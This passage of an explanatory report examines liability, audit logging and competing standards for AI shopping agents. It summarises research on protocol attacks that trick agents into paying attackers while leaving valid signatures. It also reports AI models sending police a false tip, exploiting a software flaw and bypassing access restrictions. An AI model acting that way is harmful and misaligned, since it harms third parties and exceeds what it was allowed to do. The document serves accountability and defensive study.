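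Visa's rules of 24 October 2026, as Chargeflow summarises them, require an agent to buy only within the criteria the cardholder set. TinyFish's *When the first agent purchase gets disputed* quotes another of the rules, which makes the cardholder responsible for anything a registered provider's agent does, "as if the cardholder initiated the transaction". So if an agent exceeds its instructions, Visa can disqualify the provider, but the cardholder is still responsible to her bank for the purchase.

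She may get the money back anyway. *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), by Goodwin, a law firm that advises payment companies, points out that federal credit card rules let consumers dispute charges for goods they did not accept. A buyer who dislikes what her agent chose can try to present her complaint that way, and in practice the shop bears the loss if she succeeds. Visa has not explained how a card issuer should weigh her responsibility for the agent against such a claim. So either the user or the shop pays, though neither misread anything.

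A debit card would probably leave her worse off. FBT Gibbons notes that the federal rule on electronic transfers treats a payment as either authorised or unauthorised. If she gave the agent access to her account, a wrong purchase probably counts as authorised. A stablecoin, a digital token whose value tracks a currency such as the dollar, would protect her even less. Coinbase's x402 protocol lets agents pay this way instantly, without chargebacks. The lack of chargebacks may be acceptable for a data lookup costing a fraction of a cent, but not for a purchase like her boots.

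American Express offers the clearest exception. In April 2026 it announced that it would protect cardholders from charges caused by a registered agent's mistake, if the agent had sent signed proof of what the cardholder wanted. It hasn't said whether shops will have to reimburse it. Chargeflow points out that American Express can set such a policy more easily than Visa because it runs its own network and doesn't need thousands of banks to agree.

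The agent provider doesn't pay in any row of the table. Network rules don't assign chargebacks to providers, and a user's claim against a provider depends on the contract she accepted. According to Chargeflow, the terms of OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet, launched on 13 November 2026, exclude any duty to fund refunds or chargebacks unless the law requires it. PYMNTS's *Wells Fargo Tells Customers They Are Responsible for AI Agents* (2026) reports that the bank told its customers this later that month.

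### What the mandate can prove

The contents of the mandate could decide whether the user or the shop pays. If it records only "boots, up to $200", the order matches and the shop has a good defence. If it also records "waterproof", the shop will struggle to show that the order followed the user's instructions. A shop would therefore prefer a vague mandate, or one it can check automatically before shipping.

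Even a perfect mandate can't cover everything. Goodwin gives the example of an agent that books a connecting flight within every limit the traveller set, but leaves only an hour to clear customs and recheck the bags. The traveller could argue that a usable ticket was an implied condition. ChatGPT Wallet avoids much of this problem by showing the user the shop, the items, the amount and the delivery details, and asking her to approve each purchase with a check such as Face ID. This gives a much clearer record of what she approved, but the agent can't complete a purchase unless she is available to approve it.

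Whoever judges the dispute also needs to see the record. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers' Instructions* (2026) notes that a bank may see what an agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorised. TinyFish found no field for a mandate's contents and no dispute code specific to agents in the public dispute guides of Visa or Mastercard.

Some of the software that handles these payments is also insecure. Louck (2026), in *Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms*, studied three platforms and found 33 vulnerabilities that don't depend on which AI model the agent uses. Of these, 11 were in CoralOS, a system for coordinating agents, 8 in Fetch.ai's uAgents, and 14 in Google's sample code for AP2. The vulnerabilities include missing identity checks and ways to spend one payment approval twice. Louck attributes three of the AP2 flaws to the protocol's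 design, so a company that wrote its own code could still inherit them. Louck demonstrated some attacks on running systems and established others by analysing code, but does not report how many shops or users are exposed.

An attack can leave evidence that looks sound, which matters for liability. In Louck's main scenario, a dishonest service tricks an agent into sending the user's payment to an attacker, and the transaction completes with valid signatures and a normal-looking audit trail. A bank that trusted the signatures could conclude that the user had approved the payment.

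In *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols*, Jiang, Yu and colleagues (2026) mathematically modelled four protocols, including AP2 and x402, and used a proof tool to search for sequences of events that would break a security property. The analysis assumes an attacker who can intercept, alter and replay messages, and an agent that may depart from what its user wanted. They found 40 previously undocumented problems. Each step in a payment can be valid by itself while the result is still inconsistent with what the user authorised, for example because the approval, the payment and the delivery happen at different times and nothing ties them together. They propose a repair for each problem they confirmed. Until those repairs are made, a valid signature is good evidence of which key signed a message but weaker evidence of what the user agreed to.

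### Insurance

Insurers could charge agent providers premiums based on their error rates, but some have moved to exclude AI from coverage. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for much of the US market, introduced optional clauses that let insurers exclude generative AI from general liability policies. Several large insurers had already asked regulators to approve their own exclusions.

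Some insurers sell cover specifically for AI. In 2025 Armilla began offering policies, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that pay when an AI system performs worse than it did in an initial assessment. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up founded to insure AI agents, requires an audit against a standard it wrote. Insurers can thus set rules of conduct without a public authority, because companies must meet those rules to get cover.

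These policies protect the businesses that buy them. A user whose agent orders the wrong boots benefits only if the provider accepts responsibility or a court imposes it. As long as providers' terms leave consumers with the loss, providers have little reason to insure against it. General liability policies mostly cover injury and property damage, so the new exclusions matter more to people outside the contract than to users. Those people may win a judgment against a company that can't pay.

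### Who gains from the terms

Visa and Wells Fargo have joined Target and Stripe in holding customers responsible for their agents' actions, as game theory predicted for terms that companies draft themselves. This may be the closest thing so far to a shared rule on agents' conduct, although it applies to users, not providers.

The more demanding prediction was that losses would move to agent providers when the customer is large enough to bargain. Goodwin reports that large merchants can shift the risk of disputed authorisation to the agent platform by contract, while smaller ones are less likely to have the bargaining power. Chargeflow advises merchants that a direct deal with a platform can include a promise to cover the agent's errors. Both sources fit the prediction, but they describe what companies can negotiate, and such contracts are rarely public.

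Who bears the loss affects how much care providers take. Suppose a provider's agents make a million purchases a month, 1% of them are wrong, and each mistake costs someone $30. The total loss is $300,000 a month. A better check on orders would cost the provider $60,000 a month and prevent half the mistakes, saving $150,000. Society gains from the check, but a provider that bears none of the loss has no direct reason to pay for it. The provider would recover the cost of the check only if it bore at least 40% of the loss, because 40% of $150,000 is $60,000. Fear of losing customers could also lead it to pay for the check, and American Express evidently expects protection to attract customers.

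Shops can respond by refusing agents. Visa puts shops on a monitoring programme if they have at least 1,500 fraud reports and disputes a month and these reach 1.5% of their online sales. Disputes over agents' purchases count. If, for example, 0.6% of a shop's ordinary orders and 6% of its agent orders ended in a dispute, the combined rate would reach 1.5% when agents placed one order in six. Nobody has published a real dispute rate for agents, but a large shop could have good reason to turn them away even if they brought it sales.

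These rules have also had little practical testing. In September 2026 Visa's chief executive, Ryan McInerney, said people had adopted AI shopping but largely not payments by agents, according to PYMNTS's *Visa CEO Says AI Shopping Has Arrived but Agentic Payments Haven't* (2026). *Agentic commerce liability is still being written*, from the payment processor Worldpay, describes the split of liability between merchant, issuer and platform as largely unresolved in disputes that go beyond straightforward fraud. A wave of disputes might force the networks to write clearer rules, or show that banks refund customers despite the terms.

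### People outside the contract

A contract can't settle what an agent owes to someone who never signed it. PYMNTS's *When AI Agents Break the Rules, Who Pays?* (2026) describes purchasing agents that agree with other buyers' agents to pay suppliers no more than a set price. The buyers might be pleased, and their contracts with their providers could all work as written, but the suppliers can rely only on public law, in this case competition law. A company whose systems an agent breaks into also has only public law to rely on. California's rule probably matters most to plaintiffs like these, because no terms of service apply to them.

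In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made it easier to sue over harm caused by AI. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems, and in some cases could have presumed that a company's fault had caused the AI's harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. Victims who need to prove fault must therefore rely on the laws of the member states, which differ.

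A separate Product Liability Directive did pass in 2024. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. Manufacturers can't exclude this liability in their terms, so it also covers cases that private agreements don't.

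It compensates people for death, injury, property damage and the loss of personal data, but not for purely financial losses, so it would not help with the wrong boots or a supplier's lower prices. It also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, which could include much of the software behind home-made agents.

For consumer purchases, the Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026. According to Chargeflow, a user would choose at first use whether her agent must get her confirmation for every contract, only for those that meet limits such as a maximum price, or for none. A provider with a conflict of interest would have to disclose it and get her confirmation. The proposal would not change chargeback liability, and Parliament and the member states have not yet agreed on a text.

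## Logging: records of what agents did

A rule about who pays is useful only if someone can establish what happened. A log is a record that software writes as it works. To help in a dispute like the one over the coat, it must contain several kinds of information, which different parties are best placed to provide.

| Question | Entry for the coat | Who can best record it |
|---|---|---|
| Which agent acted? | Muse, with the version of its model | Meta, with a signature the shop can check |
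| On whose authority? | The user, who asked it to return the boots | Meta for her words, the shop for any permission she granted there |
| What did it see? | An order containing a coat and a pair of boots | The shop for the page it sent, Meta for what the model received |
| What did it do? | Requested a return of the coat | The shop |
| When? | The time of the request | Both, since their clocks may differ |
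| Has anyone changed the record? | A fingerprint of the entry | Someone who keeps neither log |

*An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026), an individual draft posted at the IETF, sorts these entries into four types of record. Interaction records hold the user's instructions and approvals, action records hold what the agent did to other systems, and delegation records show who passed authority to whom. The fourth type tracks changes in permission, so an investigator can work out what the agent was allowed to do at any moment. A shared identifier links all four. In the coat example, the interaction record would contain the word "boots", the action record would contain the word "coat", and the link would show that one led to the other.

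### Private logs and logs that others can check

Most logs are private, like the one Muse keeps on Meta's machines. A private log is enough for an engineer looking for a bug, but much less useful to a shop that suspects Meta of leaving something out.

Kühlewind and Birkholz give the example of a user who asks her agent for a cheap flight. Her agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and she ends up with a business-class ticket she can't cancel. Each company may have a log that suggests one of the others made the mistake. Reid and colleagues see this as a general problem once agents deal with other organisations, because failures can arise between companies, where no single company's controls reach.

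A log that outsiders can check is harder to get. The company that keeps it bears the cost, while much of the benefit goes to people with a complaint against the company. Such a log also exposes the user, whose instructions may mention her health, address or employer. Kühlewind and Birkholz point out that the shared identifier would let companies follow one user's activity from service to service, which would undo the protection Poppy provides by giving her a different ID at each company. They suggest using separate identifiers, or encrypting them so that only a chosen auditor can read them. Either would help, but encryption requires someone to choose the auditor.

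### Certificate Transparency

Website certificates once posed a similar problem, and engineers largely solved it. When a browser connects to a bank's website, the site presents a certificate, a statement signed by a company called a certificate authority that a particular key belongs to that web address. Browsers trust many authorities, and any of them can issue a certificate for almost any site.

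In the summer of 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and issued more than 500 false certificates, including one for google.com. Someone used the Google certificate to intercept traffic from about 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all in Iran. DigiNotar discovered the break-in that July and revoked the false certificates it found, but it did not warn the public. The fraud came to light at the end of August, about seven weeks after the intruder created the Google certificate, when a user in Iran reported a warning from the Chrome browser. Browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar, and it went bankrupt in September. Its logs were little help to investigators, because it had stored them on servers the intruder had compromised.

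Google engineers responded with Certificate Transparency, which the IETF published in June 2013. An authority submits each new certificate to several public logs. Each log returns a signed promise to add the certificate, usually within 24 hours, and browsers check these promises when they visit the site. Owners of web addresses can search the logs for certificates they never asked for. An authority can still issue a false certificate, but with these logs Google could have found DigiNotar's within about a day.

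The operator of a log might still want to change or delete an entry later. To make such tampering detectable, each log arranges its entries in a Merkle tree, which is built from hashes. A hash is a short value computed from a piece of data, and changing even one character of the data produces a completely different hash. Suppose a log holds certificates A, B, C and D. The log computes a hash of each one. It then hashes A's and B's hashes together, does the same for C and D, and hashes those two results together. It signs and publishes the final value, called the root.

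If the operator later alters B, the hash of B changes, so the combined hash for A and B changes, and so does the root. Anyone who kept the old root will notice. To prove that C is in the log, the operator supplies only D's hash and the combined hash for A and B. The person checking hashes C, combines the values in order and sees whether the result matches the root. The proof takes 2 hashes for a log of four certificates, 20 for a million and 30 for a billion. A similar short proof shows that the operator has only added entries since an earlier root. In 2021 a single flipped bit in one of DigiCert's logs made these checks fail, and the company had to retire the log.

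An operator could also show one tree to Google and a different one to everyone else. Each tree would look valid, so people outside the log have to compare the roots they receive to detect this.

Authorities had little reason to publish evidence of their own mistakes until Chrome began penalizing unlogged certificates. From early 2015, Chrome stopped showing the company's name beside the web address for new certificates of the most expensive type unless the authority had logged them. Later that year, Google checked the logs and found a certificate for google.com that Symantec, one of the largest authorities, had issued without Google's knowledge. Google required Symantec to log all its new certificates from June 2016. Chrome then extended the requirement to every public certificate issued after 30 April 2018, and it uses a full-page warning to block sites that fail the check. Apple followed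 in October 2018 and Firefox in 2025. Authorities now log nearly all certificates for public websites, since few customers would buy one that Chrome rejects.

### Who could require logs from agents

Chrome could enforce its rule because it was the most widely used browser and could check every certificate at the moment of use. The logs also held the certificates themselves, so an authority couldn't log one certificate and use another. An agent's log is usually a description of what the agent did, which may be wrong or incomplete.

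A shop could get closer to Chrome's check by accepting a return request only if it came with an independent log's receipt for that exact request. An agent then couldn't return anything there without leaving a record. The record would prove that Muse had asked to return the coat, though it wouldn't contain what the user had told Muse.

Payment networks are best placed to require receipts for purchases. Visa already registers agent providers, and it could refuse payments that arrive without a receipt. It has much less control over other actions, such as submitting a returns form. Cloudflare checks agents' signatures for the many websites that use it, and could check receipts in the same way. Shopify could add the check to all its stores at once. Insurers and government buyers could also demand logs, but only from the companies they insure or buy from.

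None of them has quite the position Chrome had, and they may not want complete logs either. Google wanted to find false certificates because they had harmed it. A shop would like a record of agents' mistakes, but a record of the prices it quoted could reveal that it charged agents more than it charged people.

### What agents record now

Companies already have a shared format for private logs. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that software teams use to trace requests through their systems, has conventions for AI agents. These give standard names to the agent, the model, each use of a tool and other details, so a company can read logs from several suppliers' agents together. The conventions leave out the conversation unless the company chooses to include it, and they don't stop the company from editing its logs. Kühlewind and Birkholz think existing methods for tracing a request between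 systems need to be extended to show whom the agent acts for and what that person permitted.

The main agent protocols mostly leave logging to whoever runs the software. The Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic introduced in 2024 to connect models to tools, recommended in its 2025 versions that client software log tool use. Agent2Agent, which Google introduced in 2025 so that agents could work together, came with similar advice for businesses. Neither protocol required anyone to keep a record or show it to the other side. The Universal Commerce Protocol only recommends that shops leave old order entries unchanged. Poppy's signed approvals are still to come.

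At least seven individual IETF drafts from 2026 propose something stronger. Sharif's *Agent Audit Trail* (2026) requires each record to include the agent's identity, the type of action, the outcome and the level of trust. Each record also contains a hash of the previous one, so altering an old record breaks the chain. But if the company holds the only copy, it can alter a record and quickly recompute every later hash. Signatures, which are optional in Sharif's draft, don't prevent this if the company also holds the signing key. To detect such changes, someone outside the company has to keep a recent hash, as with old roots in Certificate Transparency.

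Hood's *AGTP-LOG* (2026) avoids this weakness by having the platform that issued the agent's identity sign the entries, so the agent can't forge them. But the entries cover only an agent's creation, changes in its status and the withdrawal of its identity. They could show that Muse was a registered agent on the day of the return, but not what it did with the coat.

The other drafts cover narrower needs. Birkholz, Heldt and Steele's *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (2026) defines a format for recording the conversation. Stone's *AIVS* (2026) packs the proof of a session into an archive that one person can send to another. G's *COGITATOR Witness Protocol* (2026) reduces a run to a single value that anyone with the same data can recompute. Sparysh and Verteletskyi's *PALA-1* (2026) is for robots and other devices that can't contact an outside witness.

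Kühlewind and Birkholz propose a way to combine such partial records. Each party records its own part, and the shop's record describes the request as the shop received it. An independent service signs the records and registers them in a public log, which can hold just a hash of each one. In a cheaper version, the two sides send each other copies as they go, without an outside service, so neither Meta nor the shop could quietly change what it had already sent. The cheaper version may be as much as anyone would pay for in a dispute over one coat.

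The design does not work if a shop refuses to record what happened or if all the companies collude. Kühlewind and Birkholz also leave most of the detail to future standards, which the IETF has not agreed to write.

### A false tip in Philadelphia

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had told the model to make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One of the pages was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the public can send in information. Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that the model wrote "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area" and left the name and contact fields blank.

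Anthropic told the police on 7 October, 81 days later. The police then found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that the site had never forwarded it to them. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that they criticised Anthropic for taking so long.

The tip was one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). In others, Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, or got around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee. Anthropic says the cases had minimal effects. It notified the government agencies involved, but did not name the organisations publicly, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

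The website had a record of the tip from the start, but nothing on it identified an AI agent. Anthropic keeps transcripts of its tests, but finding one bad action among them is difficult. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a search for more serious incidents, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. A faulty set-up had connected the models to the internet during security tests meant to be simulations.

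Anthropic first used AI to search about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. The search missed some transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January. Staff found them only in August, while gathering material to share with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The review found the same four incidents and no others as serious. A person spending ten minutes on each flagged transcript would need about 770 working years to read them all.

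The fourth incident was discovered because an outsider was about to read the records. This is probably the best evidence for opening logs to outsiders, although it is only one case. The wider search also used Claude to judge Claude's transcripts, and an outsider might want to repeat it with a different model as the judge.

A checkable log would not have stopped the false tip, because it only helps people reconstruct events afterwards. Stopping an action requires a separate control. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that alerts a person and blocks the model when it tries to break out of a test or unexpectedly accesses the internet. The classifier might not have caught the tip either, since the July test used live websites on purpose.

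A log like those kept for certificates could have shortened the delay. The police could have set an alert for their own web address and learned within a day that an AI agent had submitted a form. A signature on the request would have revealed this with less effort, if the website had checked it.

The log would have been more useful after 7 October. The police had to rely on Anthropic's account of the test and on its search for other false tips. With a log that Anthropic could not edit, the police could have searched for their own website to check that account, and the unnamed organisations could have done the same. But the log would contain only what Anthropic's software had sent to it, unless websites refused requests without receipts.

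A fully public log would be a bad idea for a murder tip line, however. If someone asked her agent to send a tip, anyone could see that an agent had contacted the site at that time. Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that registering a record reveals this even if the log holds only a hash. A short message is also easy to recover from its hash by hashing likely messages until one matches, unless the software adds a random value before hashing. Letting each website search only the entries about itself would be safer.

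Game theory predicted that companies would neither keep full logs nor hand them over without some incentive. Anthropic has hundreds of millions of transcripts, which is evidence against the prediction about keeping logs, at least for a company that can use them in its own research. The prediction about sharing them has held up better. Anthropic has published one transcript and arranged to share others with METR, and OpenAI disclosed six cases of unexpected behaviour in September, but both companies chose what to reveal and when. Records of internal tests are also easier to share than records of tasks done for customers.

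### Logging duties in the EU

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses whether people can repay a loan, to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The companies that provide these systems and the organisations that use them must keep any logs they control for at least six months.

The Act doesn't set a log format, and Sharif wrote *Agent Audit Trail* partly to supply one. Regulators can ask for the logs, but the Act doesn't require proof that they are unaltered, and it gives shops and other counterparties no right to search them.

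These duties were to apply from 2 August 2026, but in May the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them until 2 December 2027, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. Shopping is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so even then these rules would not require Meta to log what Muse did with the coat.

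## Fragmentation: rival standards that do not join

Agent builders have written several formats for logging, and companies have proposed rival ways to find an agent, authorise it and pay through it. Some variety is normal while a technology is new. It becomes fragmentation if the rival standards last for years without working together, so that a shop must support several of them or lose some potential customers.

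### Why rivals stay apart

A product has network effects if it becomes more useful as more people use it. Its market may then tip, meaning that nearly everyone adopts one standard, as happened above the 40% threshold in the coordination game.

Companies can keep rival standards separate by refusing to connect their networks. The economists Michael Katz and Carl Shapiro showed in 1985 that firms with large networks tend to oppose compatibility, while firms with small ones tend to favour it. Suppose one messaging service has 80 million users, another has 20 million, and a new customer values a service at $1 for every million people she can reach. If the services don't connect, they are worth $80 and $20 to her, so the larger one can charge almost $60 more and still win her. If they connect, both are worth $100 to her. Customers of both services are better off, but the larger company can no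 longer charge extra for its size.

Rival standards may also stay separate because their users need different things. Suppose 60 retailers use one format and 40 travel companies use another, each suited to its trade. A company earns 1 for every company that uses its format, including itself, plus a bonus if that format suits its trade. The size of the bonus determines whether the travel companies switch to the retailers' format.

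| Bonus for the format that suits the trade | What the travel companies do |
|---|---|
| Below 21 | Switch, even one at a time |
| 21 to 60 | All gain if they switch together, but none gains by switching alone |
| 60 to 120 | Stay apart, although one format would earn more for the two trades combined |
| Above 120 | Stay apart, and two formats earn more in total |

With a bonus of 30, for example, a travel company earns 70 if it stays with its current standard. If it switches alone, it earns 61, because it reaches only the 60 retailers and itself, but if all 40 switch, each earns 100. Also in 1985, Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner found that firms can avoid getting stuck this way if they move in turn and each knows that the others would gain, because the first can switch, confident that the rest will follow. If they are unsure what the others want, they may all wait. With a bonus of 100,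 the retailers would have to pay the travel companies to join them, and could afford to.

### What converters cost

Companies that won't adopt the same format can still build bridges that convert between their formats. Connecting every pair of *n* protocols directly takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 bridges, so six protocols need 15. If each protocol connects to one shared format, six bridges are enough. Adding a seventh protocol would take six more bridges with direct connections, but only one with a shared format.

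Maintenance widens the gap between the 15 bridges and the six links to a shared format. If every protocol changes four times a year, each bridge needs eight revisions a year, or 120 in total. If the shared format also changes once a year, each link needs five, or 30 in total. A protocol can also need a converter between its own versions, as with the shops that still used version 0.4 of Poppy after version 1.0 came out.

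A converter can also pass on only what both formats can express. Suppose a user asks for waterproof boots for up to $200, and the shop's format has a field for the price but none for other conditions. The converter delivers a valid order for $200 boots but drops "waterproof", the word that would have decided a dispute over boots that leaked. If all protocols were converted through a shared format that lacked such a field, the condition would be lost between every pair of them.

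Farrell and Saloner later pointed out that converters can make matters worse, because a firm that can get by with a mediocre converter has less reason to adopt the common standard. This seems a real risk for shopping agents, since an agent that can fall back on clicking through a shop's website already has a mediocre converter for every shop.

### Instant messaging

In 1999 Microsoft released a messaging program that could reach users of AOL's much larger service. AOL blocked it, Microsoft worked around the block, and after several rounds Microsoft gave up. Volunteers had meanwhile begun an open alternative, Jabber, which the IETF published in 2004 as the Extensible Messaging and Presence Protocol (XMPP). As with email, anyone can run an XMPP server, and users of different servers can write to each other.

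XMPP seemed to have found a large sponsor when Google built Google Talk on it in 2005 and connected the service to other companies' servers the next year. But the other large services didn't connect in return. In 2013 Google's chief executive, Larry Page, complained that Microsoft was linking its users to Google's service without opening its own. That year Google introduced Hangouts, which did not exchange messages with outside servers. Facebook let people use XMPP programs to reach its chat until 2015, but never let its users write to people on other services.

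WhatsApp is the most telling case for agents because its engineers built it on a modified version of XMPP, an open standard, and WhatsApp still kept its network closed. It took until 2022 for the EU to pass a law requiring the largest messaging services to let rivals connect on request.

### HTML

HTML, the language of web pages, also split, but the two sides eventually agreed. In the early 2000s the W3C was planning a stricter successor that would be incompatible with existing pages. In June 2004 people from Mozilla and Opera asked a W3C workshop to extend HTML instead, but most attendees voted against it. Apple, Mozilla and Opera then set up their own group, the WHATWG, and began writing what became HTML5.

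The W3C adopted the browser makers' text as its starting point in 2007, but the two groups later split again because the WHATWG wanted one continuously updated document and the W3C wanted numbered, finished versions. For several years they published slightly different HTML specifications. In May 2019 they agreed that the WHATWG would maintain a single text and the W3C would review and endorse snapshots of it.

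The two histories differ mostly in who gained from separation. A messaging company with a large network kept customers by being closed, whereas a browser maker that interpreted pages in its own way would have annoyed its users. Website owners also wanted to write each page once. The W3C had no browser to sell, so it lost little by giving up its rival text. The browser makers were also few enough to settle the matter among themselves, which suited them better than it suited those who had hoped the W3C's wider membership would decide.

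### Agent standards by layer

In December 2026 agent standards resemble HTML in some layers and messaging in others.

| Layer | Question it answers | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tool access | How does an agent use a database or a program? | Largely settled on the Model Context Protocol (MCP) |
| Agent to agent | How does one agent hand work to another? | Largely settled on Agent2Agent (A2A) |
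| Company identity | Which company's agent is this? | Web Bot Auth leads |
| Discovery | Where is the agent, and how can others reach it? | About half a dozen proposals |
| Authorisation | What may it do, and for whom? | Several proposals, two with the same name |
| Shopping and payment | How does it order and pay? | Rival protocols from large companies |

MCP spread because it saved everyone work. Five model developers and 100 tool makers might need 500 connectors without a shared format, but only 105 with one, because each company writes its own side once. OpenAI and Google adopted MCP within five months of its release, although Anthropic, a direct competitor, had designed it. OpenAI adopted it even though the theory might have predicted that the company with the largest user base would refuse. The tools belonged to other companies, which did not want to write a connector for each model,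 and OpenAI was competing on its models, not its connectors.

A2A had a rival in IBM's Agent Communication Protocol until the two merged in 2025. In *Protocols Are Converging. Identity Is Not* (2026), the blogger Rod Trent reports that Google has since moved A2A into the Agentic AI Foundation, where MCP already was, and calls A2A and MCP the two protocols that businesses have to implement. The foundation had 305 members by 22 October 2026, less than a year after its launch (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026). New members that quarter included the Royal Bank of Canada, the Chinese payments company Ant Group and, as an associate, the US standards agency NIST.

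Some commerce protocols do different jobs, so there is less rivalry than their number suggests. Visa's protocol mainly helps a shop recognise a trustworthy agent, while Google's AP2 records what the user approved. The Universal Commerce Protocol, from Google and Shopify, can carry AP2 records and work over MCP or A2A. It overlaps much more with the Agentic Commerce Protocol, which OpenAI and Stripe introduced in September 2025, because both describe how an agent checks out at a shop. A shop that wants orders from both Google's and OpenAI's users may have to support both protocols.

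Supporting several protocols costs some shops more than others. If each connection costs $50,000 to build, a shop that supports six protocols spends $300,000. A platform with a million shops also spends $300,000, which is 30 cents a shop. Fragmentation therefore probably does the most harm to shops that run their own checkout, and gives them a reason to move to a platform.

Payment companies also have more to lose from a common format than toolmakers did, because each earns fees when agents use its credential. Their position is closer to AOL's than to Mozilla's, so rival credentials may last even if the formats around them merge.

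Chinese companies have joined the shared layers while building their own payment layer. An Alibaba engineer told the IETF in July 2026 that the company was deploying MCP, and engineers from Alibaba, Huawei and China Mobile helped propose new IETF work on agent communication. In January 2026 Ant Group's Alipay published a separate Agentic Commerce Trust Protocol with Alibaba's Qwen assistant and other partners. The split follows the existing divide between Alipay and the Western card networks, and it should matter mainly to people who buy across the border.

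China has had a dispute like the one between Amazon and Muse. In December 2025 ByteDance released a phone assistant that operated other companies' apps by reading the screen and tapping buttons. Some users found that WeChat had logged them out. Within days ByteDance had stopped the assistant from operating WeChat and restricted its use in financial apps and some games. WeChat was able to refuse the assistant without a shared format.

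### The IETF's July polls

By March 2026 the IETF had so many scattered proposals that it held a session to sort them. The Internet Society's *Coordinating Agent To Agent List of efforts (catalist)* (2026) describes the session's purpose as coordinating the work and summarising what other bodies were doing.

In July, at the IETF's meeting in Vienna, engineers proposed a working group on agent communication. They wanted a "session" layer beneath MCP and A2A. In their example, an agent has arranged a business trip through several other agents, and the user then asks it to cancel the hotel but keep the flight. The instruction has to reach the right agents along the chain and stop only the hotel booking. IETF attendance records list 368 people at the session, and about 200 answered most of the chairs' questions. The draft minutes from the IETF (2026) give the results, which are not binding.

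| Question | Yes | No | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the need for interoperability clear? | 155 | 30 | 8 |
| Is the initial scope correct? | 38 | 124 | 40 |
| Should the IETF form a group with this charter? | 154 | 51 | 5 |
| Would you write or review drafts? | 137 | 17 | 40 |
| Would you implement the protocols? | 42 | 28 | 40 |

Despite the vote of 38 to 124, most participants apparently wanted the work and expected to rewrite the scope, since the same people voted three to one to form the group. Laurent Ciavaglia, one of the proposers, added that people should not confuse "is it correct" with "is it complete". The last two rows are more worrying for a body that prides itself on running code, because three times as many people offered to write or review documents as to build anything.

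The critics doubted that there was demand for the layer. Santosh Pallagatti asked why the people behind MCP and A2A, which already manage sessions at scale, would rebuild on a new IETF foundation. Maxwell Gerber noted that the next version of MCP was dropping its own sessions. Stephen Farrell suggested letting others produce a proof of concept and then filling the gaps. Grace Rachmany thought that what the proposers called fragmentation might just be early experimentation. On the other side, Suhas Nandakumar described dozens of agent frameworks, each with its own way of sending messages, joined by custom code. Connecting every pair of thirty such frameworks would take 435 bridges.

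Ted Hardie proposed that the group define how context, the information that ties a task together, passes between organisations, so that MCP and A2A developers would not see its work as a replacement for their protocols. Several others supported this. The chairs had already made clear that the group could coordinate with those projects but not direct them. The meeting ended without a final decision on the charter.

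### Discovery and the November meeting

Two days earlier, another session had discussed how agents find each other. Most of the competing proposals use the domain name system (DNS), the internet's address book. *Ein halbes Dutzend Vorschläge will KI-Agenten ins Adressbuch des Internets schreiben*, an article in the German newsletter Domain Brief, describes proposals from companies that run or sell domain names, including Verisign and Identity Digital. These companies could earn money if every agent needed a name. The article adds that some of the proposals cover different parts of the problem and could work together.

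Participants in the session could not agree on how far discovery should reach. Finding a printer in an office is an old problem with known solutions, while finding any agent on the internet that can translate French would require something like a search engine. Eric Rescorla called the question of whether to use DNS "comically premature". The minutes from the IETF (2026) record no poll, and the responsible area director, Éric Vyncke, said at the end that he was unsure whether a group would be formed.

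IETF's *Discovery of Agents With Names* (2026), the ballot on an early version of the group's charter, shows that Roman Danyliw of the steering group blocked that version on 31 August, asking among other things how discovery "between organizations" differed from discovery across the whole internet. The IETF page for the approved charter, last updated on 22 October, lists the group as active. The approved charter limits the work to a local network, a single organisation, or parties that already have a trust relationship. It leaves out searching the wider internet, managing agents' identities and judging whether to trust them. Agents may therefore get a standard for finding a company's published services, but an agent that meets an unfamiliar shop will still have to decide for itself whether the shop is honest. The charter also names AGENTPROTO, the communication effort, among the groups the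 group should coordinate with.

The group thus existed before the IETF's November meeting in San Francisco. The meeting's agenda also included a session on whether to start a group for auditing agents. It scheduled Mirja Kühlewind, co-author of the auditing architecture, to explain how auditing differs from logging, and set aside half an hour to debate the scope and charter. Such a group would at least give the logging drafts a place to compete.

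Several efforts on authorisation still overlapped after the meeting. *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?* (Flanagan, 2026) identifies two independent proposals, both called AAuth. Dick Hardt's is now an input to work at the OpenID Foundation, another standards body, while Jonathan Rosenberg and Pat White's would extend OAuth. Another IETF group is trying to describe how existing identity technologies fit together.

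### Same format, different conduct

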